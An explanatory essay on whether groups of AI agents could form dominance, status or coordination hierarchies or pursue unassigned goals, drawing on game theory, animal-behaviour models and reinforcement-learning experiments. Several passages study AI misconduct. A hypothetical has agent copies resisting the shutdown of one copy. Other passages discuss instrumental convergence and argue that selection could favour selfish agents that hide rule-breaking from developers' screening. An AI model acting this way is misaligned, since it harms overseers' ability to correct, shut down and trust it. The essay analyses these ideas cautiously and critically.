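# Could AI systems form their own social hierarchies or agendas?

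## What would count as a hierarchy or an agenda among AI systems

AI systems increasingly work in groups, exchanging messages, dividing up jobs and drawing on the same limited resources. Could such groups develop a social order of leaders and followers that nobody designed, or pursue goals that nobody gave them? The answer depends a good deal on what "hierarchy" and "agenda" mean, since each word covers several things.

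Suppose a company starts six copies of the same AI model and tells them all to fix bugs in a large program. The copies share a message board and a test machine that only one can use at a time. The company appoints no leader. By the end of the day, copy 4 is posting lists of jobs and the others are working from them. When copies 2 and 5 both request the test machine, copy 2 nearly always withdraws. Most copies drop their diagnosis of a bug if copy 1 disagrees. Copy 3 has started a file of tips for fixing bugs, and the others keep adding to it, although the company never asked for one. An onlooker might conclude that the copies have a boss, a pecking order and a project of their own.

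An *agent* is an AI system that observes, decides and acts over many steps towards a goal. A *language-model agent* makes its decisions using a large language model, the kind of system behind chatbots, with tools, memory or messages attached. *The Moltbook Files* (2026), a study of Moltbook, a forum for AI agents, describes such agents in terms of perception, planning, memory and action. The six copies are language-model agents. Other agents use no language and learn a simple game from scratch by *reinforcement learning*, a form of training in which a system adjusts its behaviour to obtain more reward, a number that the designers attach to outcomes.

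A *population* is a set of agents that interact repeatedly, whether they are copies of one model or different models. A pattern in a population is *emergent* when it arises from the agents' interactions and neither their instructions nor their reward specifies it. A reward can encourage a pattern without specifying it. For example, if agents earn points for getting a shared test machine and lose points for clashing over it, one agent will probably have to give way, but the reward doesn't specify which one.

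Many emergent patterns do not involve rank. A *convention* is a shared choice that each agent follows because the others do, such as a common format for reporting faults. Conflict often starts from a *social dilemma*, in which each agent gains by making a choice that leaves all of them worse off if they all make it. *Collusion* is cooperation among agents at the expense of others, such as when trading agents jointly keep prices high. These terms describe behavior that an observer can record and do not imply that an agent has feelings or awareness.

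### Dominance, status and coordination

*The centennial of the pecking order* (Strauss, Curley and colleagues, 2022) traces the scientific study of rank to Thorleif Schjelderup-Ebbe, who reported in 1922 that the hens in a yard could be ordered by which of them pecked which. Later researchers often used access to food or mating success as a stand-in for dominance, but these turned out to correlate poorly with aggression. The resulting dispute led to a definition of dominance as a relation between two individuals in which they clash repeatedly, the same one keeps winning, and the other yields by default instead of escalating. A *dominance hierarchy* is the stable ranking formed by these relations, in which lower agents yield contested resources to higher ones.

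This carries over to machines with little change. *Emergent Dominance Hierarchies in Reinforcement Learning Agents* (Rachum, Nakar and colleagues, 2024) counts how often each agent in a pair chooses the aggressive option against the other, and records a dominance relationship when the two rates differ by more than a threshold. For the software copies, the evidence would be the log of requests for the test machine. A single withdrawal by copy 2 would not establish dominance. If copy 2 withdraws in 45 of its 50 clashes with copy 5, then copy 5 dominates copy 2, but we still know nothing about the other four.

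A *status hierarchy* is a ranking by deference, in which some agents' judgements count for more with the others, whether or not a contested resource is at stake. The nearest idea in the animal and human literature is prestige, which Strauss and colleagues describe as a non-coercive route to social power that rests on knowledge or skill. To test for status, a researcher would record each copy's diagnosis before and after it reads the others'. Copy 1 may persuade the others because it has better arguments, so the researcher would also need to have copy 1 and copy 6 offer the same diagnosis with the same reasons. Status is present if the other copies move further towards the diagnosis when it comes from copy 1.

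A *coordination hierarchy* is a division into agents that assign work and agents that carry it out. Researchers can use the message log to check who hands out jobs and whether the others do them. Developers often build this arrangement in by telling one agent to act as manager and the rest as workers. The resulting hierarchy may be useful, but it isn't emergent. Copy 4 is a better candidate for an emergent coordinator because the company gave it no such role. But it may only have been the quickest to post a list on the first morning, so a researcher would want to restart the group several times to see whether some copy always ends up in that position and whether it keeps it.

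A high rank in one of these orders need not mean a high rank in another. In *Context-dependent hierarchies in pigeons*, Nagy, Vásárhelyi and colleagues (2013) used video to record dominance among pigeons and GPS trackers to record which birds led in flight. They found a clear hierarchy in each case, and the two were completely independent. Sankey et al. (2022) report that many recent studies of animals have likewise found no correlation between leadership and dominance. There is no obvious reason to expect the two to be correlated among AI agents, so an experiment in which agents follow one agent's plan gives no evidence that they would also give up a scarce resource to it.

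### Three things people call an agenda

The file of repair tips is a *collective project*, which is joint work that agents start themselves to reach ends that people assigned to them. Nobody requested the file, but it serves the repair job. A collective project can still be unwelcome, because the term describes where the aim came from and not how much harm it does. If the copies worked together to break into another department's test machine to finish sooner, they would still be serving the assigned end, but by means that the company would never have approved.

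An agent's goal can also drift from its instructions. If the message board lets the copies upvote one another's posts, copy 6, which has been told to report faults accurately, might gradually shift to whatever sort of report gets upvotes. *The Moltbook Files* cites earlier research that found agents moving towards upvoted patterns and also slipping from their assigned roles back to the broader behaviour in the model's training data.

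An *unassigned goal* is one that agents pursue although no instruction gave it to them and no assigned task requires it. Suppose the copies work to prevent the company from switching off copy 4, on this job and the next, even though fewer repairs get done. Many people mean something like this when they talk about AI systems having their own agenda. An unassigned goal takes by far the most evidence to establish, because one has to show both that the goal lasts and that no assigned task explains it.

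Fairly simple changes to an experiment help to tell these cases apart. If the company closes the repair job, a collective project should stop because it no longer has a purpose. If a researcher clears the agents' memory and repeats the original instruction, a goal that drifted during the conversation should revert to the original, unless further training has built the drift into the model. A lasting unassigned goal should reappear in unrelated tasks, including tasks in which pursuing it puts the agents at a disadvantage. These tests are rough, because wiping the memory could also erase an unassigned goal that existed only in the group's shared notes.

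An experiment in which agents invent a division of labour to score more points shows that they can organise. That skill matters, but the experiment leaves open whether they would ever organise for an end of their own. In *Lessons from a Chimp*, Summerfield, Luettgau and colleagues (2025) at the UK AI Security Institute warn against this kind of leap. They compare research on AI "scheming", meaning the covert and strategic pursuit of misaligned goals, with attempts in the 1970s to show that apes could master language. They argue that the ape researchers read too many human traits into their subjects, relied too heavily on anecdote and lacked a strong theory of what they were testing. Studying groups of agents may make the anecdote problem worse, because thousands of messages will nearly always include a few that look like a conspiracy.

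### Measuring concentration and rank

Two numbers recur in research on these questions. The *Gini coefficient*, which economists use for incomes, measures how unequally a group shares something. Among AI agents that something is usually attention, in the form of upvotes or replies. To calculate it, take the difference between every pair of agents, average these differences (counting each agent's zero difference from itself), and divide by twice the mean:

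G = Σ|xᵢ − xⱼ| / (2n²m)

where n is the number of agents, m is the mean, and the sum runs over all ordered pairs. Take five agents and 100 upvotes. If each agent gets 20, G is 0. If one gets 60 and the others 10 each, G is 0.4. If one gets all 100, G is 0.8, the highest value possible for five agents; in a very large population the ceiling is close to 1.

*The Moltbook Illusion* (Li, 2026) cites a Gini coefficient of 0.979 for upvotes on Moltbook, from Tunguz's crawl of nearly 100,000 posts. That is extreme, but a high Gini is easy to overinterpret. If 100 upvotes are spread as evenly as possible over 1,000 agents, 900 agents get none and the Gini is 0.9, even though no agent was favoured. The Gini is also the same whether one agent leads every week or a different agent gets lucky each time, and only the steady leader would suggest status. A website that places popular posts at the top can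 also concentrate upvotes without any agent deferring to another.

Researchers test for a linear hierarchy by looking at groups of three, or triples. If A dominates B and B dominates C, a linear hierarchy requires that A dominate C. A triple that meets this condition is *transitive*, and one in which C dominates A instead is a cycle. *The network motif architecture of dominance hierarchies* (Shizuka and McDonald, 2015) describes a measure called triangle transitivity, which is the proportion of transitive triples among those in which every pair has interacted.

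Suppose that among four agents, A beats B, C and D, while B beats C, C beats D, and D beats B. Of the four possible triples, the three that include A are transitive and B-C-D is a cycle, so 75% are transitive. Chance alone would give the same share on average. Three pairwise contests have eight possible outcomes, of which six give a clear ranking and two give a cycle, as *Advancing preference testing in humans and animals* explains for the analogous case of choices between options. A result is therefore evidence of a hierarchy only to the extent that it exceeds 75%.

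Shizuka and McDonald test whether a pattern could arise by chance by keeping the record of who met whom, assigning the winners at random 1,000 times, and comparing the real group with the random ones. In 97% of the 172 animal groups they tested, transitive triples were more common than expected by chance. If six agents have all met and a coin flip decides the winner of each pair, 720 of the 32,768 possible outcomes are perfectly linear orders, about 2%. One such order is therefore only suggestive, but many in a row would be hard to explain by chance.

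Another problem is that the measure ignores any triple in which two members never met, which may be nearly all triples in a population of thousands. A linear ranking also doesn't show what caused it. Strauss and colleagues conclude that an animal's rank depends on its own attributes, on chance and on social context. If six different AI models compete, the most capable may win every contest and the least capable may lose every one, with no social process involved. A ranking among copies of a single model is more interesting because they start out equal.

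### Four rival explanations

Any pattern a study reports should be tested against four ordinary explanations before anyone speaks of AI societies with wills of their own. More than one explanation may apply to the same result.

AI agents may form a hierarchy because they are responding to incentives. The agents that Rachum and colleagues trained formed dominance hierarchies under a standard learning algorithm, with no built-in reward for high rank. Agents earned more reward by being aggressive towards opponents that would back down and by backing down from those that wouldn't. The resulting hierarchy is still real, but these incentives weaken the case that the agents have a drive to dominate. Researchers can test the explanation by changing the rewards and seeing whether the ranks change too.

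Language models also imitate human text. Their training data are full of bosses, rebels and courtiers, and of textbook accounts of the experiments that researchers now run on them. *The PIMMUR Principles* (2025), an audit whose September 2026 version covers 576 simulation studies, gave six leading models the instructions from each study and asked them to infer its aim. They were right in 65.2% of cases, and in about 84% for strategic games and social dilemmas. A model that can recognise an experiment when asked is not necessarily influenced by that knowledge during the experiment, but the audit also has evidence of such influence. In one simulation, agents chose friends and enemies in line with a well-known theory that the enemy of my enemy is my friend, and some of them cited the theory in their reasoning. When the auditors gave the agents more varied profiles and made them work out who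 liked whom through conversation instead of from a list, the share of relationships that fitted the theory fell from 60.7% to 34.4%.

A *setup artefact* is a result that comes from the experiment's prompts, names, tools or rules rather than from the agents' general tendencies. In the crudest cases, the prompts include instructions to produce the reported behaviour. The prompts in one study of fake news included an instruction to show confirmation bias. When auditors deleted it, the share of agents that believed the false story fell from 56.1% to 32.8%. Names can also affect the result, since a model that knows other agents only by name and number of friends may simply prefer certain names.

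It is hard to say how common such steering is. In the audit, language models flagged 50.6% of prompts as containing too much of it, but one model flagged 72% and another 27%, and their agreement with human reviewers was only moderate. Some findings also persist without the steering. In a simulation of how friendships form, a few agents still ended up with far more friends than the rest after the auditors hid the friend counts and had the agents get to know one another by talking.

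Hidden human steering is mainly a danger outside the laboratory. On an open platform, a person can tell an agent what to post, or post in its name, and readers see only the agent. Li looked for such steering on Moltbook by examining the timing of posts. Li reasoned that agents left alone run on a regular schedule and that human intervention disrupts it. Among the 9,838 accounts with enough posts to classify, 15.3% kept a regular rhythm, 54.8% kept a markedly irregular one, and the rest fell in between. Li acknowledges that technical problems can also disrupt an agent's rhythm, so 54.8% may be too high an estimate of human involvement.

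## What theory predicts about rank, conventions and goals in groups of agents

Game theory, the mathematics of choices whose results depend on what others choose, can explain why one copy of a model might keep giving up the test machine to another. Biologists developed the relevant part to explain why animals of the same species seldom fight to the death. In *Game theory in biology*, Leimar and McNamara (2023) trace it to a 1973 article by Maynard Smith and Price, who introduced the evolutionarily stable strategy, which no rare alternative can outperform once nearly everyone in a population follows it.

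### Yielding without any wish for rank

In the Hawk–Dove game, two agents meet over a prize worth 2. Each either plays Hawk, and fights for the prize, or plays Dove, and backs off if the other fights. Two Doves share the prize. When two Hawks meet, each has an even chance of winning 2 or paying a cost of 6, so each expects (2 − 6)/2 = −2. An agent's payoffs are:

| | Other plays Hawk | Other plays Dove |
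|---|---|---|
| **Plays Hawk** | −2 | 2 |
| **Plays Dove** | 0 | 1 |

If the agents can't tell one another apart, a population of only Doves or only Hawks is unstable. A lone Hawk among Doves gets 2 while everyone else gets 1, and a lone Dove among Hawks gets 0 while everyone else gets −2. The population therefore settles at a mixture in which both choices do equally well. If a share p of agents play Hawk, a Hawk expects 2 − 4p and a Dove expects 1 − p. These are equal when p is one third. Each agent then expects 2/3, and one meeting in nine ends in a fight.

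Now suppose both agents can see who ranks higher, and the lower-ranked one always yields. The higher-ranked agent gets 2 and the lower-ranked one gets 0, for an average of 1, because nobody fights. If the lower-ranked agent fights, it gets −2 instead of 0, and if the higher-ranked agent yields too, it gets 1 instead of 2. Neither gains by changing its behaviour alone, so the ranking is stable even though neither agent cares about rank for its own sake.

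The lower-ranked agent still gets less than the 2/3 it could expect in the mixed population. In a bigger group, only the agents near the bottom do worse. If six agents form a strict order and meet equally often, their average payoffs from top to bottom are 2, 1.6, 1.2, 0.8, 0.4 and 0. Four of the six get more than 2/3, so a majority would have reason to prefer the hierarchy.

The calculation treats each contest separately, but over a long series a low-ranked agent might keep fighting until its opponent learns to back off. It loses 2 in each fight compared with yielding and gains 2 from each later uncontested win, so a challenge that takes ten fights leaves it better off only after more than ten such wins. Ranks should therefore be harder to overturn when the agents expect few further meetings.

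Yielding also depends on fights doing enough harm. Leimar and McNamara note that when the prize is worth more than the injury, the stable strategy is for everyone to play Hawk. If we reduce the injury from losing from 6 to 1, a fight is worth 0.5 to each agent on average, while yielding is worth nothing. When two software copies clash over a test machine, each may lose only the second it takes to send another request, and in that case the theory predicts constant fighting and no hierarchy.

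Animals fight most dangerously when they have little future to protect. Newly emerged honeybee queens, for example, fight to the death because at most one of them can inherit the colony. An AI agent whose developer will shut it down after the job also has no future to protect, but this would matter only if its training had led it to weigh its future.

### How early wins can turn into rank

The Hawk–Dove calculation shows why a ranking might last but takes the ranking itself for granted. Bonabeau, Theraulaz and Deneubourg (1996), in *Mathematical Model of Self-Organizing Hierarchies in Animal Societies*, proposed a way for one to form among identical individuals. They had been studying paper wasps, whose colonies have at most about 20 members that differ little from one another. In their model each individual has a score, F, which starts at zero, rises by 1 with each win and falls by 1 with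 each loss. The chance that individual i beats individual j is

P = 1 / (1 + e^(−η(Fᵢ − Fⱼ)))

where η, the steepness, sets how much a gap in scores matters. Two newcomers have equal scores and an even chance. After one contest their scores are +1 and −1, a gap of 2. With a steepness of 1, the winner's chance in the rematch is 1/(1 + e⁻²), or about 0.88. If it wins again, its chance rises to 0.98. In effect, a coin flip has settled their relationship.

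The winner also carries its score into contests with others. Biologists call this a *winner effect*, and they call the matching drop after a defeat a *loser effect*. Leimar and McNamara report that these effects are common among animals but not universal.

Forgetting works in the opposite direction. In the model, scores drift back towards zero between contests. If the gap of 2 shrinks by 10% each round, the winner's advantage falls from 0.88 to 0.67 after ten quiet rounds and to 0.56 after twenty. Ranks form when contests come quickly enough to outpace the forgetting, and dissolve when they don't. Lacasa and Luque, in *Bonabeau hierarchy models revisited*, derived the threshold for a simplified version in which any two agents may meet. When wins and losses count equally, it is

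ρ = 2μ(N − 1) / (ηN(1 − μ))

where ρ is the chance that an agent has a contest in a given round, N is the number of agents and μ is the share of the score that fades each round. For six agents with a steepness of 1 and 10% forgetting, ranks form once the chance of a contest exceeds about 19% a round. With 20% forgetting, the threshold rises to about 42%.

Above the threshold, who ends up on top depends largely on luck. In *A piecewise linear model of self-organized hierarchy formation*, Miyaguchi, Miki and Hamada (2020) studied 32 identical agents and found several stable arrangements at the same contest rate, including one with 8 agents in the upper level and one with 12. Starting conditions and chance determined which one appeared. For the same reason, Bonabeau and colleagues predicted that a group which separates and later re-forms will often settle into a different order. They cite an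 experiment on cockroaches in which only about half of the hierarchies returned to the same order. If the six software copies were restarted many times and copy 1 came out on top every time, luck would be a poor explanation.

The exact threshold is less reliable than the general idea. Stauffer reports in *Phase transition in hierarchy model of Bonabeau et al* that the sharp switch from equality to hierarchy in the original simulations was an artefact of their assumptions, and that changing a rule restored it. Lacasa and Luque then analysed the changed rule and found that a group that starts out equal stays equal at any contest rate, unless it is disturbed strongly enough. In *Self-organization and time-stability of social hierarchies*, Hickey and Davidsen (2019) modelled contests in which the winner takes a fraction of the loser's status. Depending on the settings, the group ended up with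 either a broad spread of status or one individual holding nearly all of it. Before reaching the second outcome, the group could stay in an intermediate state for so long that an observer would think it was stable. Researchers running a short experiment on AI agents could make the same mistake.

It is also uncertain whether animal hierarchies form this way. Bonabeau, Theraulaz and Deneubourg (1999), in *Dominance Orders in Animal Societies*, warned that winner and loser effects are equally consistent with the rival view that some individuals were stronger all along. Chase and Lindquist (2016), in *The Fragility of Individual-Based Explanations of Social Hierarchies*, found that both kinds of model predicted the results for isolated pairs of animals but did not explain dominance in groups.

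For AI agents, the mechanism needs a record of past contest results, which further training, an agent's memory or a public log could provide. A language model that doesn't learn between contests and keeps no notes has no winner effect. But software can also keep a perfect record. With no forgetting, the threshold in Lacasa and Luque's formula drops to zero, so even rare contests should eventually produce ranks.

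### Leaders whose advantage passes to their offspring

Mao and Tino (2026), in *From Cooperation to Hierarchy*, built a simulation in which leaders' standing reinforces itself over generations. Simple agents roam a landscape, gather food in groups of three and reproduce. In each group, one agent becomes the speaker and the other two listen. An agent's chance of becoming the speaker rises exponentially with its ability score. With a selection parameter of 1, an agent with an ability of 101 speaks 58% of the time when grouped with two agents at 100. If the chance were proportional to ability, it would speak 34% of the time.

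Agents with higher ability also get a larger share of the food and have more offspring. A child's ability is much closer to that of its stronger parent, so parents with abilities of 100 and 110 produce a child with an ability of 109.5, before any random mutation. An agent's ability never changes during its lifetime, so the feedback occurs through its descendants, who inherit the advantage and are more likely to lead.

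Mao and Tino measured hierarchy by how consistently influence flowed in one direction. Their index is 0 for perfectly layered groups and close to 1 for groups with no clear direction. They ran each combination of settings 20 times for 30,000 steps. When mutations were very small, the index stayed above 0.9 and no stable hierarchy formed. Medium-sized mutations gave mixed results, while large ones reliably produced layers. The size of the initial differences between agents mattered much less. A likely reason is that inheritance pulls each generation towards its strongest members, so without large enough mutations the agents become too alike for any to stand out.

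The simulation is weaker evidence that agents would invent leadership, because its rules require every trio to have a speaker and favour able speakers. AI agents also don't breed as the simulated ones do. The nearest equivalent would be developers copying the instructions or saved memory of whichever agent did best, which could similarly entrench an early leader's advantage.

### When any leader will do

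Agents that all want the same thing can still need a leader. Suppose a company assigns six copies of an AI agent to fix six bugs and judges them only on how many they fix together. Each copy should take a different bug. If the copies are identical and have the same information, they may all pick the same one. If they pick at random, the chance that all six choices differ is 720 in 46,656, or about 1.5%, so they would need about 65 attempts on average.

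Any visible difference between the copies solves this. Copy 1 could take the first bug, copy 2 the second and so on. Game theorists call this *symmetry breaking*, which means using some difference, however meaningless, to get agents in the same position to do different things. The copies could equally agree that the lowest-numbered copy will hand out the jobs, or the highest-numbered one, or whichever posts first. The leader is useful, but it is no better suited to the role than any other copy. Once the others expect instructions from it, a copy that ignored those instructions would only cause confusion. This creates a coordination hierarchy in which, unlike in Hawk–Dove, no copy gives anything up.

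Conventions can arise in much the same way. Two formats for reporting faults may work equally well if everybody uses the same one, and if each agent copies the majority, a small early lead may determine which format the group adopts. A group can also get stuck with the worse format. If the current format is worth 1 to each agent and another would be worth 2 if everyone used it, an agent that switches alone still gets nothing, because nobody can read its reports.

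An arbitrary difference can also settle real conflicts of interest. In some versions of Hawk–Dove, the agents avoid fighting because whoever arrived first always wins. Leimar and McNamara describe an attempt to test this on speckled wood butterflies, whose males occupy patches of sunlight. Researchers netted the owner of a patch and released him after another male had moved in. The newcomer won every time, which looked like a pure convention. But in later field observations, returning owners usually won back their patches after a contest in the air. Leimar and McNamara conclude that owners tend to win mainly because they are stronger or value the territory more. Likewise, the choice of leader among AI agents may look arbitrary only because nobody has checked whether the leader had better information, such as a fuller view of the program's files.

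### Arguments for goals that nobody assigned

Agents don't acquire new goals in any of these models. The main theoretical reason to expect that they might is *instrumental convergence*, the idea that the same means are useful for many different goals. For example, an agent that repairs software and one that translates novels can both do more with extra computing time, and neither can work once someone switches it off.

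Suppose an agent must choose between a path that leads to one outcome and a path that leaves three others open. If its goal is equally likely to be any of the four outcomes, the second path is the right one three times out of four. Keeping resources and staying switched on resemble the second path because they leave more options open. But developers don't pick goals at random. An agent whose job is to write one report and stop gains little from extra computing time once it has finished the report.

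An agent that seeks resources to complete an assigned task is still pursuing the assigned goal. Seeking resources could become a goal of its own if training rewarded it across so many tasks that the agent kept doing it where it no longer helped. Instrumental convergence explains why training might do this, but not how often a lasting goal would result.

Needing the same means can lead agents to cooperate or compete. Agents with unrelated tasks would all benefit if the company bought more computing time, so they have a reason to cooperate. If the amount is fixed, each hour that one agent takes is an hour the others lose, and their situation again resembles Hawk–Dove.

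Hendrycks (2023) argues in *Natural Selection Favors AIs over Humans* that AI agents will vary, that people will keep and copy the more successful ones, and that competition will favour selfish traits, meaning traits that help the agents spread at the expense of humans. This argument doesn't require any single agent to work out that power is useful. For example, one company might tell its agent never to break the law, and another might tell its agent not to get caught. The second agent has more options and will sometimes do better, so other companies will copy it. Agents that preserve themselves and gain influence would spread for similar reasons. *An Overview of Catastrophic AI Risks* (2023) adds that an AI can be selfish in this sense without malice, for example by putting many people out of work without having any idea what a human is.

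Small advantages add up quickly under selection. If 1% of agents have a selfish trait and people copy those agents 10% more than the others in each generation, the selfish agents would be a majority after about 49 generations. Hendrycks points out that AI generations could be far shorter than human ones.

Developers do the selecting, however, and they can select against such traits. In the same example, if developers also removed 10% of the selfish agents in each generation, the trait would slowly die out, since 1.1 × 0.9 is 0.99. Hendrycks anticipates this objection and answers that competition will push companies to cut back on oversight, and that careless developers will outcompete careful ones. Screening also removes only the faults that developers can detect, so it could favour agents that hide their rule-breaking. The disagreement is about whether screening will outweigh the commercial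 advantage, and evolutionary theory doesn't determine the strength of either. Hendrycks calls the scenario he uses to illustrate the danger speculative and far from certain.

Another objection is that agents may not last long enough to have agendas. Many run for a single task and keep no memory of it, so they can't build up a rank or work towards something next month. This is a good reason to doubt that individual agents will plot over the long term, but it weakens the selection argument less. People reuse the underlying model, the instructions and any shared notes, so a trait could spread through thousands of short runs, much as genes spread through short-lived insects.

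Copies with one shared task may also have little to fight over. If both agents in the Hawk–Dove game care only about their combined payoff, a fight gives them −4 and every other outcome gives them 2. Neither has any reason to fight, and it makes no difference which of them yields. This depends on how the company scores the copies, not on their being copies. If it judges each copy on its own list of bugs, they compete for the test machine again under the original payoffs.

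Even if selection did spread selfish traits, the agents would not necessarily act together. Hendrycks's core argument does not imply that they would be loyal to one another, and agents that compete for influence might obstruct each other as readily as they obstruct people.

### Which game real agents are in

All of these predictions depend on the payoffs, which are often unclear for real agents. Biologists have the same problem. Many have analysed cooperation as a repeated Prisoner's Dilemma, a two-player social dilemma in which each side gains by letting the other down. Leimar and McNamara doubt that the game matches many interactions in nature. For instance, some researchers concluded that sticklebacks approaching a predator together were playing this game and returning favour for favour, but others have disputed both claims. Leimar and McNamara also suggest that animals often follow simple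 rules that work well enough instead of calculating the best response.

Designers write the reward for agents that learn by trial and error, so they know what the agents gain from each outcome. This makes the Chicken Coop experiment by Rachum and colleagues, which used a contest much like Hawk–Dove, a fairly direct test of the theory. The theory is harder to apply to language-model agents. Designers can tell them in a prompt that a clash loses them six points, but the agents' earlier training determines whether they act as if they cared about points.

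If copy 2 nearly always withdraws when copy 5 wants the test machine, it may be avoiding a damaging clash, following a harmless rule about whose turn it is, or imitating a polite colleague from its training data. If it is avoiding damage, it should start to fight back once clashes do almost none. If the copies share one goal and only need to take turns, it should keep withdrawing. If it is imitating polite people, the wording of the request will probably matter more than how damaging a clash would be.

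## Experiments with agents that learn by trial and error

Agents that learn only by trial and error have never read anything, so if they form ranks, they can't be copying the behavior from human writing. The most direct experiment of this kind is the Chicken Coop.

### The Chicken Coop

Rachum and colleagues put six agents in each population. In every episode, the program sorts them at random into three pairs, and each pair plays one round of Chicken, a game with the same structure as Hawk–Dove. Each agent has its own neural network, the adjustable mathematical function that turns what it observes into an action. All it observes is a number that identifies its opponent, so it has no view of earlier rounds. Its payoffs are:

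| | Other plays Hawk | Other plays Dove |
|---|---|---|
| **Plays Hawk** | −10 | 5 |
| **Plays Dove** | −2 | 0 |

If agents could not tell their opponents apart, playing Hawk and yielding would do equally well when 5 in 13 agents played Hawk, and each agent would lose about 0.77 points a round on average. When one agent in a pair always plays Hawk and the other always yields, the two average a gain of 1.5 points a round.

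Rachum and colleagues trained 300 populations separately. They set the threshold for dominance at a 55-percentage-point gap between how often each agent in a pair played Hawk against the other. In the four sample populations they plotted, every pair of agents developed a dominance relationship.

The 300 populations settled into 248 different hierarchies, and only 17 of those contained a cycle. Each agent's rank seems to have been a matter of luck. If each population's hierarchy were drawn at random from the 720 strict orders, we would expect about 245 different ones. But the outcome for each pair can't have been random independently of the others, since independent coin flips would produce a strict order only about 2% of the time. An agent's results against one opponent must have affected its results against the others. This is probably because each agent uses a single network for all its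 opponents, so learning to attack one makes it more ready to attack the next, which would be much like the winner effect in animals.

To find out whether agents need to recognise each other, Rachum and colleagues sometimes replaced the opponent's number with a random one. They varied how often this happened from never to always, in steps of ten percentage points, and trained ten populations at each level. The more reliably the agents could identify their opponents, the wider the gaps in aggression became. Because the researchers changed nothing else, the result is good evidence that recognition helps to cause the hierarchy. If the queue for a shared test machine hid which copy had sent each request, the copies probably could not form a hierarchy in this way.

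### How the ranks last and spread

Rachum and colleagues describe the agents as enforcing their hierarchy. When a subordinate plays Hawk against an agent that dominates it, both usually lose 10 points, whereas the subordinate would have lost only 2 by yielding. A challenge benefits the subordinate on average only if the dominant agent backs down more than about 62% of the time.

"Enforce" may overstate what the agents do. When challenged, the dominant agent plays Hawk, as it always does against that opponent. It can't see the challenge coming or remember it afterwards, so it isn't reacting to a breach of the rules. The order lasts because each agent defends its own place in it. No agent punishes a challenge to another agent's rank.

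The hierarchies also persisted after some of their members were replaced. Rachum and colleagues placed agents from ten trained populations among untrained newcomers, with each newcomer taking the number of the agent it replaced. After training the newcomers, they checked whether the relationships among the newcomers alone matched those among the agents they had replaced. With two experienced agents and four newcomers, the median match was 80%, compared with 50% expected by chance.

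Newcomers could have reproduced ranks they had never seen because the experienced agents treated them according to the old ranks. Suppose copy 3, which ranked between copies 2 and 4, stays while the other two are replaced. It will yield to the new copy 2 and attack the new copy 4. The new copy 2 learns that attacking works, the new copy 4 learns that it doesn't, and they carry these habits into their encounters with each other. If no experienced agent ranks between two newcomers, both get the same treatment and chance decides their order. With two experienced agents chosen at random from six, half of the newcomer pairs will on average have at least one between them. If all of those pairs match the old order and half of the rest do so by luck, the expected match is 75%, close to what the experiment found.

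Agents can therefore inherit a hierarchy they did not help create. Replacing some members of a group with fresh copies may not reset the hierarchy if the remaining members still treat each position as they did before.

### The comparison with animals

Rachum and colleagues compared their agents with 14 flocks of four hens, which other researchers had watched for two days. Hens and agents both tended to keep their positions, whether high or low. The comparison is loose because the methods differed considerably and the agents' averages included only populations with a strict order.

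Rachum and colleagues also compared 30 populations of twelve agents with 20 groups of twelve male mice, observed for 22 days. In both, the top and bottom ranks were the least likely to belong to a cycle. Simple counting could produce this pattern, so it may not reflect a shared feature of social life. A cycle of three agents takes up three neighbouring ranks. It can fall in ten places among twelve ranks, and only one of those includes the top rank, while three include the sixth. The researchers also chose the agents' learning rate, which sets how much each round of experience changes their behaviour, to make the agents as similar to the mice as possible. They mention fish as another species with similar hierarchies but don't compare the agents with fish numerically.

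The stability of the ranks in the main result also depends partly on the learning rate, which the researchers chose. In preliminary experiments with higher rates, agents held a rank for a while and then moved to a different one, as animals also do.

### When agents learn to attack

In *Multi-agent Reinforcement Learning in Sequential Social Dilemmas*, Leibo, Zambaldi and colleagues (2017) showed that learning agents could become aggressive without any reward for aggression. A sequential social dilemma is a social dilemma that plays out over many moves, so agents have to learn how to cooperate or attack as well as which to choose. The researchers trained pairs of agents in a game called Gathering. Each apple is worth 1 point, and apples grow back after a delay. An agent can also fire a beam, and two hits remove the other agent for a set time. The hits earn no points, but they leave the attacker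 alone with the apples.

After 40 million steps of training, agents fired more often where apples were scarce. When apples grew back so quickly that one agent couldn't collect them all, the agents had no reason to attack. They also fired more often where a hit removed the rival for longer. In the Hawk–Dove analysis, by contrast, greater harm from fighting makes agents more likely to yield, because two Hawks that meet both risk injury. In Gathering, the agent that hits first gets the apples and its rival loses time. Making conflict more damaging should therefore discourage attacks only if the attacker is likely to suffer too.

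Giving agents larger neural networks, and so more capacity to learn, made them attack more in Gathering but cooperate more in another game, Wolfpack. In Wolfpack, two wolves hunt a third agent and get a larger reward if both are close by at the capture. Leibo and colleagues attribute the different results to which behaviour is harder to learn. Hitting a moving rival takes more skill than collecting apples, and hunting together takes more skill than hunting alone. If they are right, more capable agents will be better at whichever difficult strategy is rewarded, whether that means attacking or cooperating.

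Agents that gave more weight to future rewards also attacked more, probably because removing a rival brings no immediate gain. Agents that trained on a larger store of past experience attacked less, and Leibo and colleagues attributed this to their rivals getting better at dodging. Each game had only two agents, so the experiments could not produce a group ranking, but they do show that shortage alone can lead to conflict.

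### Punishment and pointless rules

Agents can also learn to punish others for breaking a rule, even one that serves no purpose. In *Spurious normativity enhances learning of compliance and enforcement behavior in artificial agents* (2022), Köster, Hadfield-Menell and colleagues had groups of eight agents forage for berries worth 4 points each. One kind of berry was poisonous. A hundred steps after an agent ate it, later berries were worth only 1 point. The delay made it hard for the agent to work out which berry had caused the drop.

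Each agent has a beam that takes 20 points from the agent using it and 35 from the target. In one version of the game, the poisonous berry is taboo. The other agents see any agent that eats one in a different colour, and an agent that zaps the offender gains 15 points instead of losing 20. Another version adds an identical taboo on a harmless berry.

The agents learned to avoid the poison only when there was a taboo against it. With that taboo, the group earned more in total, even after subtracting the losses from punishment. Adding the pointless taboo helped further, and for a period in the middle of training, groups with both taboos earned the most.

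Köster and colleagues think this is because agents have to become good at punishing before others have much reason to obey, and a second taboo gives them more offenders to practise on. When the researchers placed agents alone in a room with a single object, those trained with both taboos avoided the harmless forbidden berry and were quicker to zap a marked agent. The link between early punishment and later health was less consistent. Among the 15 populations with only the poison taboo, those that punished more early on spent much less time poisoned later (a correlation of −0.79). Among the 15 with both taboos, the correlation was −0.39, which could easily be chance.

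However, the researchers, not the agents, chose which berries to forbid, and they set a 15-point reward for zapping offenders. That reward gives an agent reason to enforce a rule whatever its purpose. The experiment is evidence that agents will enforce a pointless rule when rewarded for it, but it doesn't show where such a rule or reward would come from.

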